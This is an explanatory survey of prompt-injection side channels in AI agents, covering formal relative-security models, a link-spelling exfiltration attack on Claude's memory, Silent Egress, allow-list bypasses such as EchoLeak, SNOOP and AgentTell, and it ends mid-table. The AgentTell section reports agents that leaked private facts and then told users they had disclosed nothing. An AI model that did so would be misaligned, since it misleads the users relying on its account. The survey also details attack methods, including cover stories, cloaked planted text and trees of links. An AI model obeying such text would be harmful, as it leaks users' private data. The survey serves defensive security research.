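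In this version, the stranger can only learn whether a private value equals the approved reply. He can learn more under PlanTERS, because the arguments of an injected call can depend on the agent's entire memory, which includes the approved reply. For example, he could plant text instructing the model to send the approved offer immediately if the notes mention a divorce, and to send nonsense otherwise. The monitor blocks the nonsense, so he learns from an early offer that the notes mention a divorce. He can get up to one bit per round this way, about a question of his choice.

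PlanTERS counts steps rather than seconds, and Dongol does not measure how long a step takes. Mail delivery and the model's varying speed add noise, which may hide the timing difference in a single round but not necessarily over many. If the assistant held each reply until a fixed time after its approval, the offer would arrive at the same moment in both cases. This would delay every message, in addition to requiring the approvals.

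### Allow-List: whether a permitted page opens

Another way to restrict a tool is to limit its arguments. In Allow-List, the monitor lets the agent open only one web address, a newsletter's. The user asks for a summary of an email, and the plan doesn't open any pages.

Dongol first tests two planted instructions. One tells the agent to open the attacker's page with the secret in the address, and the monitor refuses the request. The other tells it to open the newsletter, and the monitor allows the request, which contains no secret. The agent is relatively secure against both.

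A third instruction combines the two and tells the agent to open the newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor allows the request to the newsletter and blocks the one to the attacker's page. A step-level observer sees whether a request went out, so he learns whether the secret is 0. Even with only one permitted address, the presence or absence of a request can reveal up to one bit.

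The event-level verdict misses this leak because one run contains a visible call and the other does not. The attack also requires an observer who can see requests to the newsletter, such as its publisher. If the monitor revoked the page tool as soon as the agent had read the email, it would refuse the request in both cases. That would not hinder this plan, but a plan that had to open a link from the email could not finish.

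### Permission Probe and Tagged Dual LLM: refusals that others can see

The monitor in Permission Probe bases its decision on a secret. For example, a private setting might give the flat-hunter's assistant access to a folder she shares with her divorce lawyer. Her plan only displays the stranger's email, but that email contains an instruction to save a note in the folder. If the setting is on, the call succeeds. Otherwise, the monitor refuses it. The stranger cannot see the folder, so he learns nothing at the event or step level, and Dongol proves this for every one-call attack. But if he receives an error message that names the refused tool, he learns the setting.

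Leaving the tool's name out of the message would not help, because the attacker can learn the answer from any sign of a refusal. The assistant would have to show refusals only to the user. An attacker who can see them could test one setting after another and learn up to one bit from each.

In Tagged Dual LLM, the agent from the CaMeL discussion, replies draw on private notes, so the monitor refuses to send any reply. If the stranger can't see refusals, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves. A log that shows only the name of the refused tool is also harmless, because the monitor refuses every time, whatever the notes contain. But if the stranger can read a log that includes the refused message, the quarantined model can leak far more than one bit to him by copying the notes into the message.

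Dongol recommends keeping refusals from revealing arguments. That is enough for Tagged Dual LLM but not for Permission Probe, where the refusal itself depends on the secret.

Conditional Fetch leaks a secret through reads rather than refusals. An injected program opens one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on the secret. PlanTERS counts opening a page as a read of untrusted content, not as a call, so a monitor that restricts only calls allows it. The agent is secure if the attacker cannot see reads, but here he runs the server, so he sees which page was opened and learns one bit. The monitor can close this leak by also refusing reads from the attacker's sources once the agent has read untrusted text. An agent that has to follow a link from one untrusted page to another could not work under this rule.

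### Refusals that the agent passes on

An outsider may also learn of a refusal from the agent. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text tells an agent to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses, and the agent infers that the file exists and emails this to the attacker. Labels do not stop the email, because the refused call returned no value to label. PlanTERS does not cover this attack either, since its model cannot react to a refusal.

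Chinaei's defence, ARM, records each refusal, treats the next tool call as influenced by it, and blocks that call. Chinaei acknowledges that this can block harmless calls that happen to follow a refusal. Under the published algorithm, a single refusal might even stop the agent from using tools altogether, because each blocked call is itself a refusal that marks the next call.

ARM stopped all three attack scenarios in a test, while a simpler tracker stopped none. Only one of the three involved a refusal, and it is a weak example of a leak because, unlike in Permission Probe, the refusal did not depend on the secret. The monitor refused the read because the file's path was on a list, and it would have done so whether or not the file existed. The agent could guess that the file existed but could not learn it from the refusal.

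### An experiment with two views of the same agent

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured how leakage changes with what the attacker sees. Their agent had five private items and selected two for each query. In the same task, the attacker saw either the arguments of the agent's tool call or the tool's result, repeated by the agent. They tested each of five models with 30 attack prompts and repeated the test with five random seeds.

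With GPT-4o, the arguments revealed at least one selected item in 99 per cent of attempts but both in only 49 per cent, while the repeated result revealed both every time. DeepSeek leaked almost everything in either view. With the other three models, the arguments revealed something in 27 to 31 per cent of attempts and the repeated result in 37 to 40 per cent. Those gaps are uncertain because the arguments figure for one of the three, Qwen3.5-plus, had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across seeds.

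When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private data from the prompts, leakage fell to 7 per cent or less in every case. The result for GPT-4o supports the idea that what the attacker sees matters, but the experiment measured only private text that appeared in the arguments or results, not timing, refusals or choices between harmless calls.

### The fence theorem

PlanTERS also proves that a defence called the fence makes every plan relatively secure at the event level, for runs that finish. Under the fence, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call. The theorem holds no matter which texts the model treats as instructions, as long as each instruction leads to a single call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

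The proof compares the attacked agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has seen no injected instructions. After that read, the monitor silently refuses every injected call. A refused injected call changes neither the plan's variables nor the monitor's state, so the reference agent can wait during the call, and then both agents take the same next step of the plan. Every attacked run therefore corresponds to a reference run with the same secrets, inputs and observations.

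The name "fence" comes from an instruction that stops a processor from running ahead until it knows which branch is correct. Derrick and colleagues recommend placing that instruction as late as possible, so that the processor can do more work ahead of time. In Spectre, the leaking code is already part of the program, so a fence just before it is enough. An agent's fence has to come early, because planted text adds a leaking call of its own, which the model can make at any point after reading the text.

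Dongol illustrates this with plans that include a step to lock the email tool. If the plan locks the tool only after reading the stranger's email and then a secret, the model can send the secret before the lock. Locking the tool between reading the email and reading the secret protects that secret, but the model can still send data left over from an earlier session. Only locking the tool before reading the email stops every one-call attack.

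An assistant that answers mail for weeks eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can then obey that email. Dongol therefore has the monitor return the tools only at the start of a fresh session, which clears the context. If the model cannot keep obeying forever, the theorem extends to runs that never end. A version for the step-level observer also requires that the plan's branches not depend on secrets.

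To rely on the theorem, a developer has to meet seven assumptions:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Outsiders cannot see refusals.
- Outsiders cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps, and displaying a reply has no effect that they can see.
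- A fresh session erases everything the model retained from untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan trusts.

Ordinary features can break these assumptions. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source, and a reply that loads an image from the attacker's server has an effect the attacker can see.

Starting a fresh session does not help if long-term memory carries an injected instruction into it. In SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a document or web page made the assistant store an instruction in its memory. Every later conversation loaded that memory, and the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses contained the user's messages. Dongol shows that the fence works again if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read. In his model, however, the assistant then could not load images in any conversation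 that uses the memory.

### What the fence costs

The monitor can prevent the agent from doing what the user asked. If the flat-hunter wants her assistant to read the stranger's email and answer it, the monitor revokes the email tool when the assistant reads the email, then blocks the reply. This failure does not affect relative security, because the reference agent cannot reply either. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

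One of his examples is an attack that Invariant Labs reported in 2025. A user asks an agent to look at the open issues of her public GitHub repository. One issue contains an instruction to collect private information and publish it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. A fence that revokes the tool for pull requests stops the leak, but it also stops an agent that needs a pull request to fix an issue.

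Dongol gives no completion rates, but the tests of FIDES are a rough guide. He describes the fence as FIDES's trusted-action policy with a single label for the whole context, which is close to how Costa and colleagues' basic planner works with checks on. In their tests with o1, the checks stopped that planner from completing most of its Slack tasks but few of its travel tasks. The comparison is loose, since that planner chooses its calls as it goes and its policies cover more than the fence does. Still, it suggests that the drop in completed tasks depends mostly on how often the agent has to act after reading something untrusted.

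A planner can sometimes avoid the loss by reordering the steps. If a monitor allows one email per run and the plan sends the user's calendar before reading the stranger's message, no injected email can follow. If the plan reads the message first, an injected call can use the one permitted email to send something else. Reordering doesn't help when the reply depends on the message. Having the user approve the exact text still lets the agent reply, but it requires the user's attention and allows the timing leak.

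### Leaks that relative security accepts

PlanTERS limits what planted text can add to a leak, but the plan may already leak a lot. For example, one plan compares the flat-hunter's balance with the deposit named in the stranger's email and answers "1" or "0". If planted text makes the agent send the stranger the full balance, relative security still allows it. For any two different balances, the stranger could have named the higher one as the deposit, and the reference agent would have answered "0" for the lower balance and "1" for the higher. The reference agent therefore already lets him tell apart any two balances that the attack would. But he would have needed up to sixteen emails to find a balance below 65,536 pounds, and the attack reveals it in one.

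Dongol describes the same problem using a guess at a secret instead of a deposit. He also defines a stricter property, uniform relative security, under which the reference agent's input may not depend on the secrets. For example, with the deposit fixed at 1,000 pounds, the reference agent answers "1" for balances of both 1,100 and 1,200, but the attacked agent sends a different number for each, so the attack violates the stricter property. The fence theorem and the event-level proof for Call Approval also hold for the stricter property, so the weakness does not affect them.

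Even ordinary relative security gives a useful limit on leakage if the plan reveals little. Dongol proves that a relatively secure agent reveals no more than the plan does, whatever the stranger plants. If the user fixes the sum herself, the limit is one bit. A reviewer can therefore check how much the plan reveals without considering prompt injection.

Changing an agent's tools can affect the verdict in odd ways. Suppose the plan itself sends the stranger a secret, and planted text makes the agent put the same secret in a web address. The web address reveals nothing new, so the agent is relatively secure. If the monitor then revokes the email tool, the reference agent no longer sends the secret. The web address now counts as a new leak, which makes the agent insecure even though it reveals no more than before. Combining the tools of two secure agents can also produce an insecure one. An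 agent that can only read mail and an agent that can only open web pages can both be secure, even when an agent with both tools leaks.

PlanTERS does not measure leaks in bits or assign probabilities to them. It also does not model what an eavesdropper can learn from network traffic, or tools whose reply depends on the call. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine sees the agent's query, which may contain private data, and can tailor the reply to it. In PlanTERS, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and web content arrives through a separate read.

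## Deployed assistants that may open only permitted links

In Dongol's Conditional Fetch, an injected program opens one of two pages on the attacker's server, which reveals one bit. In July 2026, a researcher reported extracting his own name, employer and hometown from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, through the same kind of channel. His site offered 27 links per page instead of two, and Claude followed one link after another. None of the requests broke the browsing tool's rule against putting private data into web addresses.

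### Which addresses the assistant may open

The stranger could add an instruction to his flat listing for the flat-hunter's assistant to append her bank balance to the address of his page and open the resulting link. The request alone would send the balance to his server, just as it would with an image whose address contains the balance.

Anthropic guards against this in `web_fetch`, a page-reading tool released to developers in September 2025. The documentation page *web fetch tool* states that "Claude is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs". Claude may open only addresses that the user has provided or that came from an earlier search or fetch. The software around the model enforces this rule, so a request to open the address containing the balance fails even if the model obeys the stranger.

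Willison (2025) thought this limit would stop the common attacks, which tell a model to encode private data in an address and then visit it. He also tested the consumer Claude app and found the same limit. But he noticed that the rule permits any address in the user's message, and many applications paste untrusted text into that message. Anthropic warned of a "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

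The rule blocks an explicit flow because the model cannot copy a secret into an address, but the model can still choose any of the permitted addresses.

### Spelling with links

Suppose the stranger's page contains 36 links, one for each letter and digit. The assistant found all of them on a page it had fetched, so it may open any of them. If planted text persuades the model to open the link that matches the first character of a secret, the stranger's log shows that character. He wrote the address himself before the assistant arrived, and it contains nothing private. The request can carry

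log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits.

The next request can carry the next character, so the order of the requests spells out a text. Repeated letters can get lost, because a tool that keeps a copy of each page it has opened may answer a second request for the same address from that copy. For example, the stranger would receive "ana" for "anna" if the second "n" never reached his server. He can avoid this by making each link lead to a new page with 36 new links. The addresses then differ at every step, and each one also shows the character's position in the text.

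More links per page mean fewer requests. The table shows how many requests it takes to send a random code of eight letters and digits, which contains about 41.4 bits:

| Links per page | Bits per request | Requests for the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 21 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 8 |
| 1,296 | 10.34 | 4 |

The last row has a link for every pair of characters, 1,296 in total. This lets an attacker spell out the answer faster, but may be less accurate because the model has to find the right link on a long page. An attacker who knows the possible answers can instead use one link for each, as with the four links for four reasons to move.

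### The web_fetch case

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes how he found this channel in the Claude app. To remember past conversations, the app condenses recent ones into a few paragraphs once a day and adds these to every new conversation. Claude can also search the older conversations in full. An attacker who can influence Claude's browsing therefore doesn't need the user to mention anything private in the current conversation.

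Paul set up a web server that logged all requests. Claude's first attempt to open the home page failed because the web company Cloudflare had added a file to his site that turned automated visitors away. After he fixed that, the request arrived. But when he asked Claude to open an address on the same server that ended in his name, Anthropic's rule blocked the request. He found by experiment that `web_fetch` accepted addresses from three places: the user's message, web search results, and links on a page it had already fetched. Because he owned the site, he could choose the links on its pages, and so which addresses Claude could open from them.

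He first put a link for each letter on the home page and asked Claude to open the one for the first letter of his name. The log showed a request for `/a`. He then put a similar set of links on every page, added a hyphen as a 27th symbol, and asked Claude to spell out his name. After the home page, the server received ten more requests, from `/a` and `/ay` to `/ayush-paul`. There are about 206 trillion possible addresses of that length, but the server generated pages only when Claude requested them.

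Paul had so far made the requests himself as the user, but in an attack, text on the page would have to get Claude to do the same thing without a request from the user. Simple injections worked unreliably, and Claude treated several of his cover stories as suspicious. The cover story that worked presented the site as a coffee shop with a security check for visiting AI assistants. Claude disclosed Paul's full name, employer and hometown, and Paul writes that nothing in the conversation showed this. Willison (2026) adds that the server showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who checked the same address in a browser would have seen nothing unusual.

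According to *The Read-Only Lie* (2026), a blog post about the case, Paul had never told Claude his hometown, but Claude inferred it from the name of a hackathon at his high school. Even if a user deletes the obvious personal facts from the assistant's memory, the model may therefore be able to reconstruct them from what remains.

The same post calculates that each request carries up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, since each page has 27 links, and estimates that the three facts take about 30 requests, or 143 bits in total. That total is an upper limit on how much information Paul's server could gain, because names and towns are not random strings. If an attacker knows that the user comes from one of 20,000 towns, learning which one provides at most 14.3 bits, even though the nine requests that spell "charlotte" could carry almost 43. The channel is slow compared with an email containing the whole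 memory, but a name, an employer and a hometown are enough to answer some security questions.

Willison reports that Anthropic paid Paul no bounty because it claimed to have already found the problem internally. Anthropic's documentation had listed earlier fetches as a permitted source of links since the tool's release, and Willison had quoted that list ten months before Paul's report. In the same post, Willison concluded that nobody could use the consumer app's tool to send out data, but his test supported only the narrower claim that the tool refuses addresses Claude has made up.

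Anthropic closed the channel by removing the third source, so `web_fetch` can no longer follow links found on the pages it fetches. *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also reports that the company has fixed the flaw. The change limits ordinary browsing. If the flat-hunter asks Claude to read a listing, Claude cannot open the floor plan or the second page of photographs unless she supplies the address or a search returns it.

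A search can still return several pages that belong to an attacker, who can see in his server log which ones the assistant opens. This channel is much less convenient for him, because the search engine decides which addresses appear and he cannot generate a new set in response to each choice.

### The planner that reads the page

Paul's attack needed a model that followed the page's instructions. That model also knew the contents of the memory, read the attacker's text and chose the next address. Anthropic's rule restricted only what the model could send out, so Paul's success doesn't show whether an agent whose planner never reads untrusted content would leak data. An agent may also reveal information through the links it picks for its own task, without following a page's instructions.

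CaMeL is such an agent. If the flat-hunter asked it when the coffee shop opens, the planner would write a program that fetches one page and asks the quarantined model about it. Text on the page could corrupt the answer but could not add 30 requests to the program. A request such as "follow the links until you find the opening hours" is harder to handle because the program would need a loop in which the quarantined model picks each link. Even then, the model's choices could not depend on the user's memory as long as the planner left the memory out of its questions to that model.

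FIDES would stop the first letter from leaking only if its policy required a trusted decision for every fetch. The policies that Costa and colleagues tested don't require one for reading pages, and the permitted-flow policy would allow the fetch because an address written by the attacker contains nothing secret. If the planner had both the memory and the page in its conversation, the letters could leak one by one.

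### Limiting the number of links or the sites

A developer who wants an assistant to follow links can limit the channel instead of closing it. Anthropic describes the `max_uses` setting in the developer version of `web_fetch` as a cap on the number of fetches per conversation turn. With a cap of ten, the value in Anthropic's example, the home page would have used one fetch and the other nine would have sent Paul's server nine characters, "ayush-pau". The count resets each turn, and an attacker can put more links on each page, so the cap mainly protects long secrets. It also blocks legitimate research that needs more than ten pages in one turn.

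*The Read-Only Lie* suggests letting the assistant follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation, which would add an extra confirmation. This would stop an attack from a page that the assistant found by itself. It would not have stopped Paul's early tests, because he named the site, and a user who asks about a particular coffee shop will usually name it too.

The post's stricter proposal is to send all outgoing requests through a gateway that makes them uniform, with addresses of fixed length and no part that the agent chooses. Fixed length would achieve little alone, because an attacker can make all 27 links' addresses equally long and look up what each one means on his server. The protection comes from not letting the agent choose any part of the request, which also means it can't follow links at all.

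The post also proposes a detector for a series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. It would have caught Paul's requests before they spelled his whole name, but it would miss links of equal length. A more robust detector would count how often the assistant picked one link out of many on the same site. But it would have to distinguish an attack from a user reading documentation, where the assistant also picks one link after another.

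### Silent Egress: private data inside the request

An attacker doesn't need such an indirect method when the assistant can send web requests to any address. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent. Its user asked for a summary of a page, and an instruction planted on that page told the agent to put a secret from its prompt into an address on the attacker's server. This is an explicit flow, because the request itself contains the secret and anyone who read the address would see it. Paul's letters, by contrast, mean something only because a secret decided which link Claude opened.

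Lan and colleagues built the agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that they ran on their own machines. They planted the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link, and delivered the page directly or through a redirect. In half of the runs, the instruction told the agent to send the whole secret at once, and in the rest to split it into four fragments and send each in its own request. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

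A request reached the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 per cent. The agent sent one in 238 of the 240 runs that asked for the whole secret, but in only 185 of the 240 that asked for fragments. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model more easily loses the longer instruction among the other text on the page, and that each further call gives it another chance to fail. Claude completed Paul's attack, which required far more than four steps, so such difficulties in a small model offer little protection in a stronger one.

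In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer looked harmless. A developer or user who checked only the answers would have missed these attacks. On 120 harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, so the injections did cause the requests it made during the attacks.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences on the version with the instruction in the body, 30 runs each:

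| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A warning in the prompt not to follow instructions from web pages | 66.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the model still attempted the request in every run, and the software blocked it every time. This was an easy test of the list, because the attacker's domain was plainly not on it. The experiment also favoured the attacker because the secret was in the prompt, the system instructions were minimal, and the model was weak by the standards of 2026. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple injections, but a deployed assistant with better training and instructions might well resist injection better than their agent did. The figures are more useful for comparing the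 defences than for estimating the risk in a product.

Anthropic's rule would refuse the requests in *Silent Egress* because the address containing the secret appears nowhere on the page. A filter that inspects addresses would do less well against those Paul used. Lan and colleagues tested a filter that blocks random-looking parameters longer than ten characters. Paul's addresses had no parameters, and his name, written with a hyphen, is exactly ten characters long, so it would not exceed the limit.

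### Permitted sites that accept data

A list of permitted domains would have stopped Paul's attack as well, as long as his site was not on it. `web_fetch` offers developers such a list. Willison considered it a much stronger protection than the rule on addresses, provided that nobody can use the listed domains to get data out, which he called "a tricky proposition". In several products, a permitted domain turned out to accept or pass on data from anyone. Willison describes four of them, and Willison also covers EchoLeak, an attack that Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025:

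| Product | What the limit allowed | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | Images from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams address forwarded the request to any server named in it |
| Salesforce AgentForce (September 2025) | Images from trusted domains | One trusted domain had expired, and the researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | Browsing on listed domains | The list included a service that lets anyone log incoming requests |
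| Superhuman (January 2026) | Images from a Google domain | Google Forms on that domain stored text from the image's address |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | Traffic to listed domains | The agent uploaded files to Anthropic's own service with the attacker's access key |

In all five cases the private data was in the request, as in *Silent Egress*. Microsoft and Superhuman issued fixes, and Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the links its agent may produce.

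Anthropic had already been warned about the route through its own service. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) described how an attacker could use the company's file service to obtain a user's data. Its author reported this to Anthropic on 25 October, and the report was closed an hour later as out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed the closure on a process error. The attack on Cowork followed in January.

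A rule on exact addresses and a list of permitted domains leave different gaps. The rule would have blocked the image address in the Superhuman attack, because the model had to write the user's emails into it. By itself, it would not cover uploads by programs the agent runs, as in Cowork. A list of permitted domains stops the agent from opening an unknown site with 27 links, but lets it write anything into an address on a permitted site.

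A developer can impose both limits, so that the agent may open only addresses it has been given, and only on listed domains. The owner of a listed site would still see which of its pages the agent opens, and Dongol's Allow-List case shows that even one permitted address can leak a bit of information. With both limits in place, the assistant also cannot look up a coffee shop for the user if the shop's website is not on the list.

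## SNOOP: inferring a research agent's private task from the links it opens

SNOOP, an attack by Liang and colleagues, exploits how a research agent normally chooses links. The attacker's page offers links on several topics, the agent opens the one that suits its task, and the server log shows which topic that was. Each further page narrows the topic down. SNOOP doesn't need the agent to follow instructions on the pages, whereas Paul needed Claude to do so to spell out his name. In tests with four agents, Liang and colleagues recovered most of the concepts in users' questions this way, and four existing defences made almost no difference.

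### Two choices in the influenza example

In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. The research agent splits the question into subtasks on deaths among children, severity, immune response and risk factors. While working on immune response, it reads a medical page where the attacker has added a link to further references, and it follows the link to the attacker's site.

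The first page there offers two links, "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms". The agent opens the second, so the server receives a request for `/ref/B`. The next page divides biological mechanisms into "Immune Response" and "Pathogenesis" (how a disease develops). The agent requests `/ref/B1`, which tells the attacker that the agent's current subtask concerns the immune response. Two choices between two links carry at most two bits, and they don't yet reveal that the task involves influenza or children. To learn more, the attacker offers narrower topics and waits for the agent to return during other subtasks.

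The attacker runs the site and sees which addresses the agent requests there, how many, in what order and when. He can add a link or a pop-up to a page that the agent reads while working, but he doesn't know the user's question or the page's topic. He can't see requests to other sites, eavesdrop on the network or change the agent.

As in Paul's attack, the addresses contain nothing private. But a link to relevant references doesn't need a cover story, while Paul had to find one that Claude did not treat as suspicious. This helps the attacker because recent models often ignore planted instructions. In the same test environment, Liang and colleagues also planted instructions to send private data directly, and the complete data reached the attacker's server in only 0.38 per cent of attempts.

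### Six ways to signal a topic

Liang and colleagues compared six channels on the influenza case. Each time, the page presented four topics, and the attacker had to work out from the requests which one the agent was looking for.

| Channel | What the attacker reads | Capacity in bits | Signal arrived | Topic correct if it did | Bits per probe (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the agent opens an optional link | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.30 |
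| Choice | Which of *k* links it opens | log₂ *k* | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.55 |
| Count | Which of *k* possible numbers of requests it makes | log₂ *k* | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.67 |
| Order | In what order it fetches *m* files | log₂ *m*! | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.55 |
| Timing | In which of *b* time ranges its request falls | log₂ *b* | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.32 |
| Size | In which of *b* size ranges its download falls | log₂ *b* | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.19 |

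Some of these need an unusual page. For presence, the page offers one optional link in each of two rounds. A request counts as 1 and no request as 0, so the two rounds give each topic its own two-digit code. For count, the agent steps through a catalogue with a "next" link until it reaches its topic. For timing, the topics appear one after another behind the same link, and the attacker measures how long the agent waits. For size, all the topics are sections of one file, and the attacker sees how many bytes the agent downloads.

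The last column is arithmetic based on the two measured rates, not a result that Liang and colleagues report. A perfect probe would carry two bits, since there are four topics. The calculation treats a missing signal as an erasure, meaning that the attacker notices it and learns nothing. It treats errors as symmetric, so each of the three wrong topics is equally likely. If a signal arrives with probability *t* and gives the right topic with probability *a*, a probe carries

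*t* [2 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/3)] bits.

This is 0.987 × (2 − 0.087 − 0.347) ≈ 1.55 for choice and 0.873 × (2 − 0.452 − 1.183) ≈ 0.32 for timing.

The bit error rates that Liang and colleagues report are close to what we'd expect if the assumption of symmetric errors holds. The attacker got 3.6 per cent of individual bits wrong for choice and 26.1 per cent for timing, while symmetric errors would produce 4.1 and 27.6 per cent. The figure for presence is less reliable, because silence also stands for 0 and the attacker can't always recognise a missing signal.

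Choice is also faster than timing. A probe takes 6.4 seconds instead of 26.5, and choice carries about twenty times as many bits per second. The other channels are less reliable because of how agents fetch pages. An agent may take a repeated page from its cache, which distorts the count, or fetch several files at once, which obscures the order. Many agents download a whole file even when they need only one section, so size often gives no signal.

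### Why SNOOP asks in stages

Liang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent with four links per page to 50 per cent with sixteen. Under the same assumption about errors, and leaving out missing signals, sixteen links carry only about 1.05 bits, while four carry 1.57, although adding links could in theory reveal more. When the topics overlapped in meaning, accuracy was 62 per cent with four links and 13 per cent with sixteen. Paul could use 27 links per page because each letter had exactly one matching link, whereas an agent looking for material on the immune response may find several links that fit.

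Asking for a very specific topic straight away also works badly. A single page identified a topic four levels down, such as a detail within a subfield, 14 per cent of the time, while a series of pages going from broad to narrow identified it 49 per cent of the time. If every step were as accurate as the first, four steps would succeed 77 per cent of the time, so the finer distinctions must be harder for the agent to signal.

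SNOOP therefore builds a tree of topics as it goes. It starts with a fixed list of broad domains, which it offers in batches. Once the agent picks "Stress", for example, the next page might offer work, family, finances and studies as possible causes. The candidates come from public databases, such as the subject headings that medical libraries use, and a language model adds more when the database has too few. If the agent ignores a page, SNOOP first repeats it, then goes back to a broader topic, then turns to another subtask. The server keeps the tree between visits, so SNOOP can continue when the agent returns.

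Finally, a language model turns the recorded choices into a question. Its prompt tells it to leave out every detail that no choice supports.

### How much SNOOP recovered

Liang and colleagues attacked two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two built for research, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. Each ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 dialogue turns from iKAT, a public dataset in which 26 invented users with written profiles talk to an assistant.

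For each question, the researchers listed up to five concepts and compared them with those in SNOOP's version. Precision *P* is the share of recovered concepts that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of true concepts that SNOOP recovered. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so an attacker can't improve it much by naming every concept they can think of. The scoring gives half credit for a somewhat broader or narrower concept. In one example, SNOOP correctly infers four of five concepts but gives "endocrine disease" for the fifth, "type 2 diabetes". Precision and recall are then both 4.5/5, and F1 is 0.90.

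The table shows averages over the three models. A path is readable if the attacker can decode at least one choice from it.

| Agent | Readable path, StackExchange | F1, StackExchange questions | Readable path, dialogues | F1, dialogue questions | F1, user profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 89% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 96% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
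| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 73% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 83% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

SNOOP used about 6.5 probes per StackExchange question and 5.9 per dialogue turn. On StackExchange, its F1 was 0.93 for finance questions but only 0.63 for technology questions. The user would probably not notice the attack. When Liang and colleagues compared Codex's answers with the accepted StackExchange answers, the share of expected concepts fell only from 0.93 to 0.87 under attack.

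The F1 scores for questions leave out runs without a readable path. Counting those runs as zero would lower the averages to roughly 0.84 for StackExchange and 0.66 for the dialogues. The set-up also made it easier for the attacker to get a path. The agents browsed a stored copy of the web, and the researchers planted the link on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in preliminary runs, about three per task. On the live web, an attacker who doesn't know the question has to guess which pages the agent will read and find a way to add a link to them.

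An F1 of 0.89 is surprisingly high for so few choices. If each page offered four links, seven pages could distinguish at most 4⁷ = 16,384 questions, and StackExchange has far more than that. The half credit and retries help, as does the fact that many questions concern common topics. But the choices clearly matter, because F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.10 when Liang and colleagues replaced them with random ones, using Codex with GPT-5.5. A reconstruction from the broad domain alone reached 0.13.

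To build a profile, the attacker also has to know which visits come from the same user. The published procedure starts with choices already grouped by question and combines the questions from a whole conversation. A real site would have to work out this grouping from its log, which could be difficult if many people's agents visit from the same cloud provider.

### The same leak without a planted link

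Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentTell* that agents reveal private facts through their choices, even on sites where nobody planted anything. They gave agents two tasks in a row on different sites. In one example, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union, then registers the user for a community event. The event's site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. All the options work equally well, and the user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. Agents that had read the membership record still registered through the union in 90.3 per cent of sessions.

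Across 20 such scenarios and six models, the agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1 per cent of 7,630 sessions. When a different fact applied to the user, they chose that same option in only 1.2 per cent of sessions, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Agents that went straight to the second site chose the neutral option 87.2 per cent of the time.

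The instruction to protect privacy failed even when the agent said it would comply. In 18.1 per cent of the sessions, the agent wrote before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it revealed the fact in more than half of those sessions. After about a third of all leaks, it told the user that it had disclosed nothing. In one case, Claude revealed the plan name by opening the help page for Premium subscribers, but said it had used the name only internally.

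The agents hid the user's accounts with banks and other services much better than they hid occupation, subscription tier and similar facts. Knowing the user's bank raised the rate of matching choices by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 73 to 96 for facts like occupation. The agents may treat naming a bank as a disclosure but not opening a page for clinicians, which also reveals something about the user.

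Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents prefer the general option when it completes the task equally well. This would help with the event registration, where the agent gains nothing by naming the union. It helps less against SNOOP, because a page on immune responses is more useful for the influenza question than a general one. The AgentTell sites were simple and artificial, and the user's instructions sent the agent directly to the site that observed it.

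### Four defences against SNOOP

Liang and colleagues repeated their attack against four defences:

| Defence | F1, StackExchange questions | F1, dialogue questions | F1, user profiles | Readable path, StackExchange | Readable path, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 94% | 83% |
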